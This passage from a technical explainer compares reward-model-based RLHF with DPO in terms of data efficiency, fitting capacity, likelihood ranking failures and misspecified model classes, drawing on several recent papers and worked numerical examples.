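The vector $w_{\text{sparse}}$ has $d$ entries, of which only $k$ are non-zero, so only $k$ features of the first token matter directly. The last term is the first feature of the pair. Shi and colleagues design this feature so that it depends on every feature of the first token:

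$$\psi(a,b)_1 = \psi(b)_1 + w_{\text{dense}}^\top \psi(a).$$

They also assume that the reference chooses the second token with the same probabilities whatever the first token was. The soft value of the future is then $\beta\, w_{\text{dense}}^\top\psi(a)$ plus a constant, and the best first-token weights are

$$\text{reward model: } w_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \text{policy: } w_{\text{sparse}} + w_{\text{dense}}.$$

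For example, with four features, let $w_{\text{sparse}} = (2, 0, 0, 0)$ and $w_{\text{dense}} = (0.3, -0.5, 0.4, 0.2)$. For the first token, the reward model has to learn one non-zero weight, while the policy has to learn the four in $w_{\text{sparse}} + w_{\text{dense}} = (2.3, -0.5, 0.4, 0.2)$.

The finished pair has the same total reward under both descriptions. The reward model does not have to learn the dense part because it scores the pair after the second token exists, when the feature $\psi(a,b)_1$ already contains that part. The policy generates $a$ before this feature is available, so its first-token weights must account for it in advance.

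### How many comparisons does the dense target cost?

Shi and colleagues prove bounds on how accurately each method recovers the true reward differences from $n$ comparisons. They measure error as the squared gap between the true and estimated differences, averaged over the training pairs. Unlike ranking accuracy, this measure depends on the sizes of the differences.

The table gives the order of each bound, without constant factors. The last column uses $d = 4{,}096$, $k = 205$ and $n = 140$ million. These values of $d$ and $k$ make 5% of the weights non-zero, in line with the few per cent that Shi and colleagues cite for real reward heads.

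| Method | Bound on the squared error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with at most $k$ non-zero weights | at most $k \log d / n$ | 0.000012 |
| Reward model with a penalty on the size of the weights | at most $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ | 0.0035 |
| DPO by maximum likelihood | at most $d/n$ | 0.000029 |
| DPO by any estimator | at least $d/n$ in the worst case | 0.000029 |

The separation is between $k \log d$ and $d$, so it would be very large if only ten features out of a million mattered. In the example it is a factor of 2.4, and the omitted constants could change that.

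The proof needs several conditions:

- Both methods already know the correct second-token weights, so they have to learn only the first-token weights.
- Each response in the dataset repeats its first token, so a comparison is always between pairs such as AA and BB.
- The comparisons cover all $d$ feature directions about equally well, and the features and weights have bounded size.
- The lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2 \log d$. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is about 140 million comparisons, if the constant is 1.

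The theorem doesn't directly extend to responses of three or more tokens, although Shi and colleagues expect the intuition to carry over.

The penalty in the second row is the practical method because it is efficient to compute. Enforcing a strict limit of $k$ non-zero weights generally requires searching over subsets of features, which quickly becomes infeasible. But the penalised version's guarantee is better than $d/n$ only when $n$ is below about $d^2/(k \log d)$, which is roughly 10,000 in the example, and the lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is far larger. The advantage over DPO is therefore proved only for the strict limit.

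A companion theorem bounds how far each method's final policy falls short of the optimum, measured by expected true reward minus the KL penalty. The shortfall is at most order $\sqrt{d k \log d / n}$ for RLHF with the strict limit, and at least order $d^2/n$ in the worst case for DPO. The DPO bound shrinks faster as $n$ grows, so the bounds show an advantage for RLHF only while $n$ is below about $d^3/(k \log d)$. The DPO bound again requires $n$ to exceed about $d^2 \log d$. Both conditions can hold only if $k$ is below about $d/(\log d)^2$, which is 59 features out of 4,096. At 5% sparsity, $k$ is above this threshold, so the theorem doesn't establish that RLHF produces the better policy.

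### Is the comparison a fair one?

Razin and colleagues object that the result requires nonstandard reward model parameterisations and an estimation method tailored to one particular true reward.

The theorem's reward model and policy are both parameterised differently from ordinary ones. The reward model scores the text after every token, with separate weights for each position, and adds the scores, instead of scoring only the finished response. The policy's features already include the candidate token, and all candidates share one weight vector, whereas an ordinary unembedding matrix has a separate row of weights for each candidate. Shi and colleagues defend this as a natural extension of linear softmax models that other theoretical work has also used. They chose the per-token reward model to match the form of the policy.

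The complaint about the estimator is more serious. Suppose both methods use plain maximum likelihood, with no limit on the number of non-zero weights. On the theorem's dataset, the reward model's score for a repeated token $aa$ is

$$\beta\,(\theta_{\text{reward}} + w_{\text{dense}} + e_1)^\top \psi(a),$$

where $\theta_{\text{reward}}$ is its vector of first-token weights and $e_1$ is the vector that picks out the first feature. The policy's implicit reward is

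$$\beta\,(\theta_{\text{policy}} + e_1)^\top \psi(a) + \text{constant}.$$

Setting $\theta_{\text{policy}} = \theta_{\text{reward}} + w_{\text{dense}}$ turns one method into the other, so both are again the same logistic regression and recover the reward differences equally well. The reward model's whole advantage comes from using an estimator that favours sparse solutions, which suits the reward weights but not the policy weights.

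The lower bound applies to "any estimator", but it assumes that DPO does not know $w_{\text{dense}}$. A learner that knew $w_{\text{dense}}$ could subtract it from the policy weights and look for a sparse remainder. Shi and colleagues' lemma about sparse deviations from a known vector would then give DPO an error of order $k \log d / n$ as well. In this task, one could calculate $w_{\text{dense}}$ from the features and the reference policy. For a real language model, the corresponding calculation is the average over $10^{250}$ continuations. DPO cannot do that calculation directly, so it needs more comparisons.

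Both models in the theorem have $d$ weights for the first token, and both can represent their targets exactly. The theorem therefore shows that models with equal capacity can need different amounts of data when the learner favours simple solutions. Whether this applies to real training depends partly on whether ordinary reward models favour simple solutions, since developers rarely limit the number of non-zero weights. Swamy and colleagues observe that large networks often find simple functions, which suggests that reward models might too, but a function that is simple for a network may not be sparse in a list of features.

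### Earlier bounds that count dimensions

An older analysis reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that the policy has more parameters to estimate. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features and policies whose log probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. Their main results treat each response as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens. They assume that the true reward is in the reward class and that the policy features can express every reward that the reward features can.

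They measure how far each final policy falls short of the highest achievable true reward, ignoring the KL penalty. Leaving out logarithms and the effect of the penalty itself, the shortfalls are of order

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

Both bounds get worse if the comparisons leave some feature directions poorly covered. When Nika and colleagues replace exact optimisation with gradient-based training, this adds an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but it doesn't change how the bounds depend on $d_R$ and $d_P$.

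RLHF's bound depends on the reward dimension, and DPO's depends on the policy dimension. If a policy needs 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO's bound is 100 times larger than it would be with equal dimensions, while RLHF's bound stays the same. The comparison also depends on the constant $\beta$, because DPO's bound grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, but a large $\beta$ also lowers the reward by keeping the policy close to the reference. Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise for DPO is a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a shortfall of the same order. The two bounds then have the same form except for the dimension.

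When DPO and RLHF share the same features and the same $\beta$, they fit the same regression and, with exact optimisation, return the same policy, as the linear bandit shows. Yet with equal dimensions and a fixed $\beta$, the formulas for their bounds appear to favour RLHF on small datasets and DPO on large ones. The crossover is at $n = d/\beta^2$, or about 410,000 comparisons for $d = 4{,}096$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The formulas differ because they describe different worst cases. The RLHF bound has to cover every $\beta$, however small, while the DPO bound is for a particular $\beta$.

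Nika and colleagues think that the reward and policy dimensions could be similar when each response is a single choice. They expect a larger gap in sequential problems, where the reward can need far fewer dimensions than the policy. They extend their analysis to sequences in which each action fully determines the next state. Text generation has this property, since adding a token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The recursion for $q^\star$ explains where the extra policy dimensions could come from. Shi and colleagues add that a gap can remain even when $d_R = d_P$, because one set of weights can be sparse while the other is dense. They also note that enlarging a policy until it can represent its target raises $d_P$, and therefore the number of comparisons that DPO needs.

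Neither set of bounds can predict how well a real model will perform. With 9,000 comparisons, 4,096 policy features and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's bound is about 4.6. Nika and colleagues confine rewards to the range from 0 to 1, so any policy satisfies this bound. Language models usually have far more trainable parameters than there are comparisons, which makes such bounds even weaker.

### Testing data efficiency on a real model

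Shi and colleagues also compared the two methods on a small language model, GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful and harmless responses. They then trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy, both starting from the fine-tuned model.

Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on two kinds of preference label, one for overall quality and one for safety. Each dataset had 9,000 training pairs and 2,000 evaluation pairs. They reduced the training data in steps to 1,000 pairs and repeated the experiments with three random seeds. Every model reached at least 85% ranking accuracy on its training pairs, so neither method failed because its models lacked the capacity to fit most of the data.

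As the training sets shrank, the explicit reward model ranked pairs more accurately than the implicit reward did, for both kinds of label. This is the direction the theory predicts, because if DPO has to learn soft values as well as the reward, its accuracy should fall more when comparisons are scarce.

The controls leave some room for other explanations. Even with a floor of 85%, the two methods may not have fitted their training data equally well. They shared basic training settings, including a learning rate of 0.0001, but the best settings for a new linear head may not be the best for DPO. Shi and colleagues say they did not tune the settings extensively. Training lasted three epochs (passes through the data), except for the reward model trained on all 9,000 safety pairs, which had six to raise its training accuracy. The extra epochs cannot explain an advantage on the smaller datasets.

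The experiment's conditions also differ from the theorem's. The largest dataset had 9,000 pairs, whereas the DPO lower bound would require about 12 million pairs for GPT-2-large, which has a hidden size of 1,280. The experiment used ordinary reward models, with no limit on the number of non-zero weights, and did not measure soft values or sparsity. The result is evidence that explicit reward learning can make better use of a few thousand comparisons, but the cause could be a simpler target or some other difference in how the two scores generalise.

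## How much capacity does it take to fit the training comparisons?

It is hard to calculate how many training pairs a whole transformer can rank correctly. The calculation is easy if training changes only the last layer. In that case, DPO has at least as many useful parameters as an explicit reward model.

### Counting parameters with a frozen backbone

Suppose training leaves the backbone alone, so that a given prompt and response always produce the same hidden state. Razin and colleagues show that fitting an explicit reward model is then a plain logistic regression. The difference between two scores is

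$$\langle \mathbf{u},\, \mathbf{h}_{x,y_w} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y_l} \rangle,$$

so each pair supplies one difference vector with $D$ entries, and the head $\mathbf{u}$ fits the pair if its dot product with that vector is positive. Swapping the label reverses the vector. If there are at most $D$ pairs and their difference vectors are linearly independent, one can solve for a head that gives every pair any margin one likes. The head can then fit every possible labelling, including labels that come from coin tosses.

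A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 covers larger datasets. Suppose the $N$ difference vectors are in general position, which means that any $D$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The share of all $2^N$ labellings that the head can fit is then

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{D-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The share of labellings that the head can fit is 1 up to $N = D$, falls to exactly one half at $N = 2D$, and drops close to zero soon after. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, has a hidden size of 2,048. A head on top of it can fit every labelling of 2,048 pairs, half the labellings of 4,096 pairs, and about one in a billion of the labellings of 4,500 pairs. Real labels are not random, though, and if the hidden states already separate good answers from bad ones, the same 2,048 parameters can fit a dataset of any size.

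For DPO, the easy case is a response of one token. Its log probability is

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \langle \mathbf{U}_y, \mathbf{h}_x \rangle - \log \sum_{v} \exp \langle \mathbf{U}_v, \mathbf{h}_x \rangle,$$

where $\mathbf{U}_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $y$. The second term is the softmax denominator. Both responses follow the same prompt, so they have the same denominator, and it cancels. The difference in implicit reward is

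$$\beta\, \langle \mathbf{U}_{y_w} - \mathbf{U}_{y_l},\, \mathbf{h}_x \rangle - \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same expression with the starting weights. This is also a logistic regression. Its inputs combine the identity of each token with the hidden state of the prompt, and it has $|\mathcal{V}| \times D$ weights, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the vocabulary size. Llama 3.2 1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which makes about 263 million weights against the explicit head's 2,048. (The model uses the same matrix to read tokens in, so this count assumes a separate copy for the output.)

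Most of those weights don't help fit the comparisons. A row receives no gradient unless its token appears as a response in some training pair, and only differences between rows matter. If $K$ tokens appear and the comparisons link them all, DPO has $(K-1)D$ useful weights. For example, if every response is "yes" or "no", only the difference between the two rows matters, and it has 2,048 entries, as many as the explicit head. With 1,000 linked tokens, DPO has about 2 million useful weights.

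So in this setting, at least, the number of parameters can't explain why DPO would be harder to fit. DPO may still be unable to fit some datasets that an explicit head can, because the head uses the hidden state after the response and DPO uses the one before it. Razin and colleagues prove that if both can rank every pair correctly, gradient descent with a small enough step drives both losses to zero.

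DPO and reward-model training may fit the training comparisons at different speeds. DPO's inputs are scaled by $\beta$, so a gradient step changes an implicit reward in proportion to $\beta^2$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the change is one ten-thousandth of what it is at $\beta = 1$. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, remove roughly one of the two factors of $\beta$.

### Longer responses

When responses have several tokens, the denominators cancel only through the first token where the two responses differ. After that, the preceding text is different in each response, so the denominators differ and the loss is no longer a logistic regression.

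A counting argument still works for ranking. At the start of DPO the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero. A small change $\Delta\mathbf{U}$ to the unembedding matrix changes the margin of pair $i$ by about $\langle \Delta\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{G}_i \rangle$, where $\mathbf{G}_i$ is the gradient of that margin. If the gradients of all the pairs are linearly independent, a single small change can raise every margin above zero and so rank every training pair correctly. Linear independence is easy to satisfy with 2,000 pairs and 263 million weights.

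However, a model that has only just ranked the pairs correctly has a loss barely below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Lower losses need bigger margins, and how a model reaches them depends on the form of its score. A loss of 0.04 corresponds to a margin of about 3.2. Once an explicit head ranks the pairs correctly, it can reach that margin by scaling up $\mathbf{u}$. A policy with $\beta = 0.01$ has to shift the log odds between the two responses by 320.

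If the two responses have 400 tokens each, this shift can be spread over 800 token log probabilities, at 0.4 per token. With five tokens each, the shift would have to be 32 per token. The preferred response usually can't contribute that much, because a log probability cannot rise above zero, so nearly all the shift has to come from making the rejected response less probable. How hard it is to reach a given DPO loss therefore depends on $\beta$ and response length as well as network size.

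### Do real models find DPO harder to fit?

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper from a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the main source for the claim that DPO needs greater model capacity to fit its objective effectively. It takes this as a sign that DPO's learning task is harder. It attributes the difficulty to the direct optimisation of token probabilities, which it argues is inefficient when the vocabulary is large and most tokens are rare. The abstract gives no model sizes, measure of capacity or figures, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is or when it appears.

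The explanation could plausibly account for slow learning. In the one-token case, a rare token that occurs in three pairs has 2,048 weights of its own and only three examples to train them on, whereas the explicit head's 2,048 weights are trained on the whole dataset. But the problem is too little data per parameter, which a larger model wouldn't obviously solve. The paper proposes removing the softmax as a fix. The softmax denominator already cancels for one-token responses, so it could require extra capacity only for longer ones.

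Other experiments found no such difference in fit. Razin and colleagues checked training loss and accuracy to make sure their comparison was fair, and Shi and colleagues reported training accuracy for the GPT-2-large experiment described above.

| Experiment | Models | Training pairs | Passes through the data | Training accuracy, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues, general chat | Six, from 1 to 8 billion parameters | 2,000 | 5 | Above 99.3% |
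| Razin and colleagues, mathematics | The same six | 1,000 | 5 | Above 99.3% |
| Razin and colleagues, graph routes | Pythia-1B | 1,000 | 15 | 100% |
| Shi and colleagues, quality and safety | GPT-2-large, 0.77 billion parameters | 1,000 to 9,000 | 3, with one exception | At least 85% |

The average loss was below 0.04 in the chat experiment and below 0.005 in the mathematics experiment. Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters, with $\beta = 0.01$ and no response longer than 512 tokens. In the graph experiment, the model had to distinguish a route that visits every point of a ten-point graph and returns to its start from a sequence that does not. Values of $\beta$ between 0.005 and 0.1 gave similar results.

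The models in these experiments had so much spare capacity that the experiments could not have detected a moderate difference in how much each method needs. Two thousand binary labels contain at most 2,000 bits, and the smallest model in the chat experiment had more than a billion trainable parameters. A method that needed ten times as much capacity as the other would still have fitted the data. These results are therefore compatible with the workshop paper's claim if its experiments used much smaller models or many more pairs.

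Differences in training time could also reconcile these results. Lin and colleagues found comparable fits on models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, but they gave DPO two passes through the data and the reward model one, and set DPO's learning rate five times lower. They chose these settings with a search, so the comparison is reasonable, but the two methods reached similar fits on different schedules. If an experimenter stopped both after the same number of steps, DPO might have the higher loss and seem to need a larger network when it only needed longer training. However, Shi and colleagues had to give the explicit reward model extra passes on one dataset.

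### What would an adapter experiment need?

Low-rank adapters suit this question because adapters of the same rank on the same backbone add the same number of parameters under either loss. But even the smallest adapters are large compared with most of the datasets above. In Llama 3.2 1B, a rank-1 adapter on a single 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has 4,096 weights, and one in each of the model's 16 layers brings the total to 65,536. In a sweep over ranks with 2,000 pairs, both methods would probably fit perfectly at every rank.

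Instruction tuning takes more adapter capacity than preference training because each example supplies hundreds of tokens to predict, while a preference pair supplies one bit. Results about adapter rank from instruction data therefore don't apply directly to preference data.

An experiment could avoid this problem by fixing the rank and adding pairs until a method fails to fit them. It would have to train each method until its loss stopped falling, to separate capacity from training speed, and keep the unembedding matrix frozen so that DPO did not get millions of extra trainable weights. Running it with real labels and again with shuffled ones would help identify the cause of any gap between the methods. Shuffled labels have no true reward behind them, so both methods can only memorise them. A gap that appeared with shuffled labels would therefore come from the form of the score. If the gap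 appeared only with real labels, the more complicated target that Shi and colleagues describe would be a better explanation.

### Low loss and the wrong ranking

All the accuracies so far use the reward, explicit or implicit. DPO models look much worse when judged by raw likelihood. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, counted how often a trained policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They prefer this measure to reward accuracy because users receive samples from the policy, and sampling does not depend on the policy's ratio to its reference.

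Most of the models tested, all from 2023 and early 2024, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On one validation set, four models scored between 40% and 42%, which is worse than guessing. Length is part of the reason, because every extra token lowers a response's probability and raters often prefer the longer response. Dividing each log probability by the response's length raised the scores to 53% or 54%.

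A low DPO loss doesn't rule out such errors, because the loss measures only movement away from the reference. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response a log probability that is $c$ higher than the chosen response's. The policy reverses this order only if its implicit reward margin exceeds $\beta c$, which corresponds to a loss below $\log(1 + e^{-\beta c})$.

| Reference's log-probability gap in favour of the rejected response | Loss needed to reverse the ranking, $\beta = 0.01$ | Loss needed, $\beta = 0.1$ |
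|---|---|---|
| 9 (the egg example) | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.000045 |

Two responses of different lengths can easily differ by 50 or 100 in log-probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, training would then have to bring the DPO loss on that pair very close to zero before the model's ranking of the two changed.

Chen and colleagues found that DPO mostly failed to correct the reference model's ranking errors when they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers. In the Pythia run that they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew. Yet when the held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Raw ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

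That last detail suggests that Pythia had the capacity to rank the pairs by likelihood and that sensible training stops before it does. Even an ideal policy might not rank them all correctly. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, the optimum of both DPO and RLHF satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^\star(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^\star(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

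In the egg example, with 70% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor adds $0.847/0.1 \approx 8.5$ to the log odds against the vague answer. The reference model's log odds favour the vague answer by 9, so the optimal policy is still slightly more likely to give it.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to estimate the accuracy each of the four models would have had at the optimum. Across a range of $\beta$ values, the median estimates by raw likelihood were between 93% and 99%, far above the actual 40% to 42%. They conclude that the DPO objective is badly suited to correcting the reference model's mistakes.

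The size of the gap needs careful interpretation, though, because the estimate describes a policy that has moved much further from its reference than developers normally allow. When all the raters agree, $\alpha = 1$ and the optimum lies at infinity, so the estimate replaces $\alpha$ with a number just below 1. Two of the four models were trained with RLHF rather than DPO and scored similarly, as one would expect if the penalty for leaving the reference is largely responsible for the gap. An explicit reward model has no reference to overcome, so we can't infer relative capacity by comparing its accuracy with a policy's raw likelihood accuracy.

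### When both responses become less probable

DPO can also reduce its loss while making the preferred response less likely. In the egg example, let the reference log probabilities be −24 for the six-minute answer and −15 for the vague one. If training moves the model's log probabilities to −26 and −25, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.0. The margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37, as in the earlier version of the example, but the six-minute answer is now about one-seventh as probable as it was at the start. Yang and colleagues describe the general problem as optimising a relative advantage over the reference instead of absolute agreement with the raters.

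*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) notes that the likelihoods of both responses frequently fall under DPO, and that the policy then tends to produce responses unlike any in the data. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the dominant influence of rejected responses on the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ times as large as the gradient with respect to the preferred response's probability. If the preferred response has a log probability of −20 and the rejected one −25, the factor is about 148. This ratio grows as training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It is only a rough guide to how a network behaves, since training adjusts shared weights and not the probabilities of whole responses.

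Another explanation in the literature is a "squeezing effect" in the softmax. Suppose that at some point in a rejected response, the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the response continues with C. A gradient step that lowers C's log probability raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.042 and 0.002. B has lost more than half its probability, although nobody marked it as bad. If the preferred response uses B in a similar context, B's probability can fall there too, because the network shares weights across contexts. The problem is worse when the two responses have similar hidden states.

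*3D-Properties* (2024) also traces the instability to interactions between the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses. The rejected response's likelihood drops drastically, training degenerates into suppressing responses, and probability spreads to responses that are not in the dataset. DPO worked better on responses sampled from the model being trained than on responses from other sources.

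A good fit to the training comparisons is weak evidence about a policy's capacity. A network too small to represent the optimal policy could still rank every training pair correctly by implicit reward if it suppressed the rejected responses and let their probability shift to whatever other responses its weights allowed. The DPO loss contains no term for responses outside the pairs, so it would not increase even if those responses were poor.

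### Labels that no model can fit

Some training loss remains however large the model is. If 70% of raters choose the six-minute answer and 30% the vague one, and the dataset includes all their labels, no model can predict more than 70% of them correctly. The lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the split,

$$-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.61.$$

A model with a loss of 0.61 on such data has fitted it perfectly. If each pair has only one label, this minimum no longer applies, because a large model can memorise the minority votes along with the majority ones. Very low training losses may therefore reflect memorised noise. A smaller model that does not fit some of these labels may match the raters' actual preferences more closely.

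Cyclic preferences are the other limit on fitting the comparisons, and they break the condition of general position in the last-layer calculation. The difference vectors for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero, so no head can have a positive dot product with all three. The same is true of DPO's inputs. These cycles can occur only when a dataset compares several responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with one pair per prompt has none.

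Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out how cycles interact with capacity. They write the reward as $g(\phi(x,y))$, where $\phi$ is the model's representation of a response and $g$ turns it into a score. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of raters who prefer one response to another, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that $\phi$ cannot tell apart. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the noise floor, is then exactly

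$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce.

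Their example is the two-to-one cycle used earlier to show the limits of the Bradley–Terry model. One representation has a single feature, with the same value for A and C, and the other has two features and distinguishes all three responses. The losses below are averages over the three comparisons, with the best possible reward for each representation.

| Representation | Noise floor | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total loss |
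|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, A and C identical | 0.637 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Two features, all distinct | 0.637 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.693 |

The richer representation removes the embedding loss but exposes the cycle, which adds just as much to the loss, because in both cases the model can do no better than give every response the same score. The cycle adds far less to the loss here than ordinary disagreement between raters does.

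Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest representation can be worse than a medium-sized one. They prove lower bounds on the two terms of the excess loss, which move in opposite directions as the representation gets richer. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

The decomposition is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion about the best achievable fit. A richer representation is assumed to keep every distinction that a poorer one makes, so the function $g$ can ignore the new detail and reproduce the old reward. The lowest achievable loss therefore cannot rise as the representation gets richer. An intermediate minimum must have some other cause, such as incomplete optimisation of the reward.

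They extend the analysis to DPO by using features of each partial response instead of the whole response. If those features identify each partial response well enough, any score for a whole response can be split among its tokens, so adding up token scores doesn't limit the fit further. Their lower bound multiplies the squared embedding error by 8 for DPO and by 2 for reward models, but the inequality behind both bounds supports only 2, so the difference doesn't show a fourfold penalty for DPO. For example, the KL divergence between a 60% and a 50% preference is about 0.020, which is twice the squared difference of 0.01, whereas a coefficient of 8 would require at least 0.08.

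Their DPO experiments did not compare policies of different capacity either. They kept one policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards over groups of responses that a given representation could not distinguish. Policies trained separately at each dimension could have adjusted their rewards to the groups and might have fitted the preferences better.

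## What happens when a model cannot represent its target?

If both methods had unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisers, any difference between their final policies would come from their objectives and model classes, not from scarce data or poor training. Shi and colleagues study this idealised setting. They judge a policy by its *value*, meaning its expected true reward minus the KL penalty. The comparison has four cases:

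| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | The two methods are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy class does not contain it** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When the reward class matches the policies' implicit rewards, it contains the true reward if and only if the policy class contains the optimal policy. This rules out the two cases in which one method has a guaranteed advantage.

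When both classes contain their targets, both methods find the optimal policy $\pi^\star$, as in the equivalence results above. Yang and colleagues offer a proof that $\pi^\star$ need not minimise the DPO loss, but they give each pair one fixed label, so neither method has a finite best fit. This problem doesn't arise if the labels occur in Bradley–Terry proportions, as Shi and colleagues assume.

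### A policy that can only change length

Shi and colleagues prove the other cases with small constructed examples, most of which use essentially the same policy class. It is easier to picture with answers of different lengths. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities are in the ratio

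$$\pi_\theta(\text{short}) : \pi_\theta(\text{medium}) : \pi_\theta(\text{long}) = 1 : e^{\theta} : e^{2\theta}.$$

A positive $\theta$ favours longer answers and a negative $\theta$ favours shorter ones, so no value of $\theta$ makes the medium answer the most or least probable of the three. The implicit reward rises by $\beta\theta$ with each step up in length.

Suppose the short and long answers each have a reward of 12 and the medium answer has 0, with $\beta = 1$ and $\theta$ limited to the range from −2 to 2. The ideal policy would split its probability between the short and long answers and reach a value of 11.59, but no policy in this class can do that. An unrestricted reward model learns the three rewards correctly. The second stage of RLHF then moves $\theta$ to 2 or −2, because favouring either extreme makes the medium answer less likely, and the value rises from the reference's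 8.00 to 9.93.

DPO stays at $\theta = 0$, which leaves the reference policy unchanged. The long–medium comparisons favour a positive $\theta$, the short–medium comparisons favour an equally negative one, and the short–long comparisons, where raters split evenly, favour zero, so zero is the best compromise.

RLHF is at least as good as DPO in this case, which follows almost directly from the assumptions because RLHF's second stage finds the best policy in the class for the true reward. The example shows that RLHF can be strictly better, though it relies on large rewards. For a small change in $\theta$, the gain in reward outweighs the KL penalty only if the good answers' reward exceeds $3\beta$.

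In the opposite case, the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model's score can only rise or fall steadily with length. The same three-way compromise then leads the reward model to give every answer the same score. RLHF has no reward differences to optimise, so it stays at the reference's 8.00. DPO fits the comparisons with an unrestricted policy and reaches 11.59.

### When neither class contains its target

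RLHF and DPO still perform equally here when the reward and policy classes match, but online DPO, which trains on fresh pairs from the current policy, can do better than both. For example, suppose the one-parameter policy is unchanged, but the long answer has a reward of 24, the short answer 12 and the medium answer 0. Offline DPO converges to $\theta \approx 0.76$, with a value of about 15.6, because the short–medium comparisons still favour shorter answers. In online DPO, the policy produces fewer short answers as $\theta$ rises, so short–medium pairs become rare in its training data. Nearly all the remaining pairs favour longer answers, so $\theta$ rises to its limit of 2, where the value is about 20.3.

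Online DPO doesn't help when the short and long answers are equally good. To see why, compare how the two methods update the policy. The gradient of a policy's value is

$$\nabla V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y')\big)\big(\Delta r^\star - \Delta \hat r\big)\Big],$$

where $\Delta r^\star$ and $\Delta \hat r$ are the true and implicit reward differences between the two answers. Up to a constant, the online DPO update has the same form, with $\sigma(\Delta r^\star) - \sigma(\Delta \hat r)$ in place of $\Delta r^\star - \Delta \hat r$. RLHF therefore responds to errors in reward, and online DPO responds to errors in predicted preference.

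These errors can point in opposite directions. At $\theta = 2$, with rewards of 12, 0 and 12, the policy makes these errors:

| Pair | True difference | Implicit difference | Error in reward | Error in predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | 12 | 2 | 10 too low | 12 percentage points too low |
| Long over short | 0 | 4 | 4 too high | 48 percentage points too high |

RLHF keeps $\theta$ high because avoiding the medium answer improves its objective more. Online DPO moves $\theta$ back towards zero because its larger error is the strong preference for long over short.

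The PILAF sampling scheme partly corrects for this by drawing more pairs with large implicit reward differences, where the sigmoid is flat. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO with PILAF approximately follows the RLHF gradient, with an error that can become large when rewards are large or the policy fits them badly. In the example with equal rewards of 12, online DPO still returns to $\theta = 0$ with PILAF.

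Shi and colleagues show online DPO failing in the case of a good reward class and a weak policy class, and succeeding when the classes match. But online DPO with true preference labels never uses the reward class, so it cannot explain the different outcomes. With rewards of 24, 0 and 12, online DPO would reach $\theta = 2$ whatever reward model RLHF had. With rewards of 12, 0 and 12, it would stay at $\theta = 0$ even if the classes matched. Whether fresh samples help depends on the true reward, the policy class and the sampling scheme.

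### When one class contains the other

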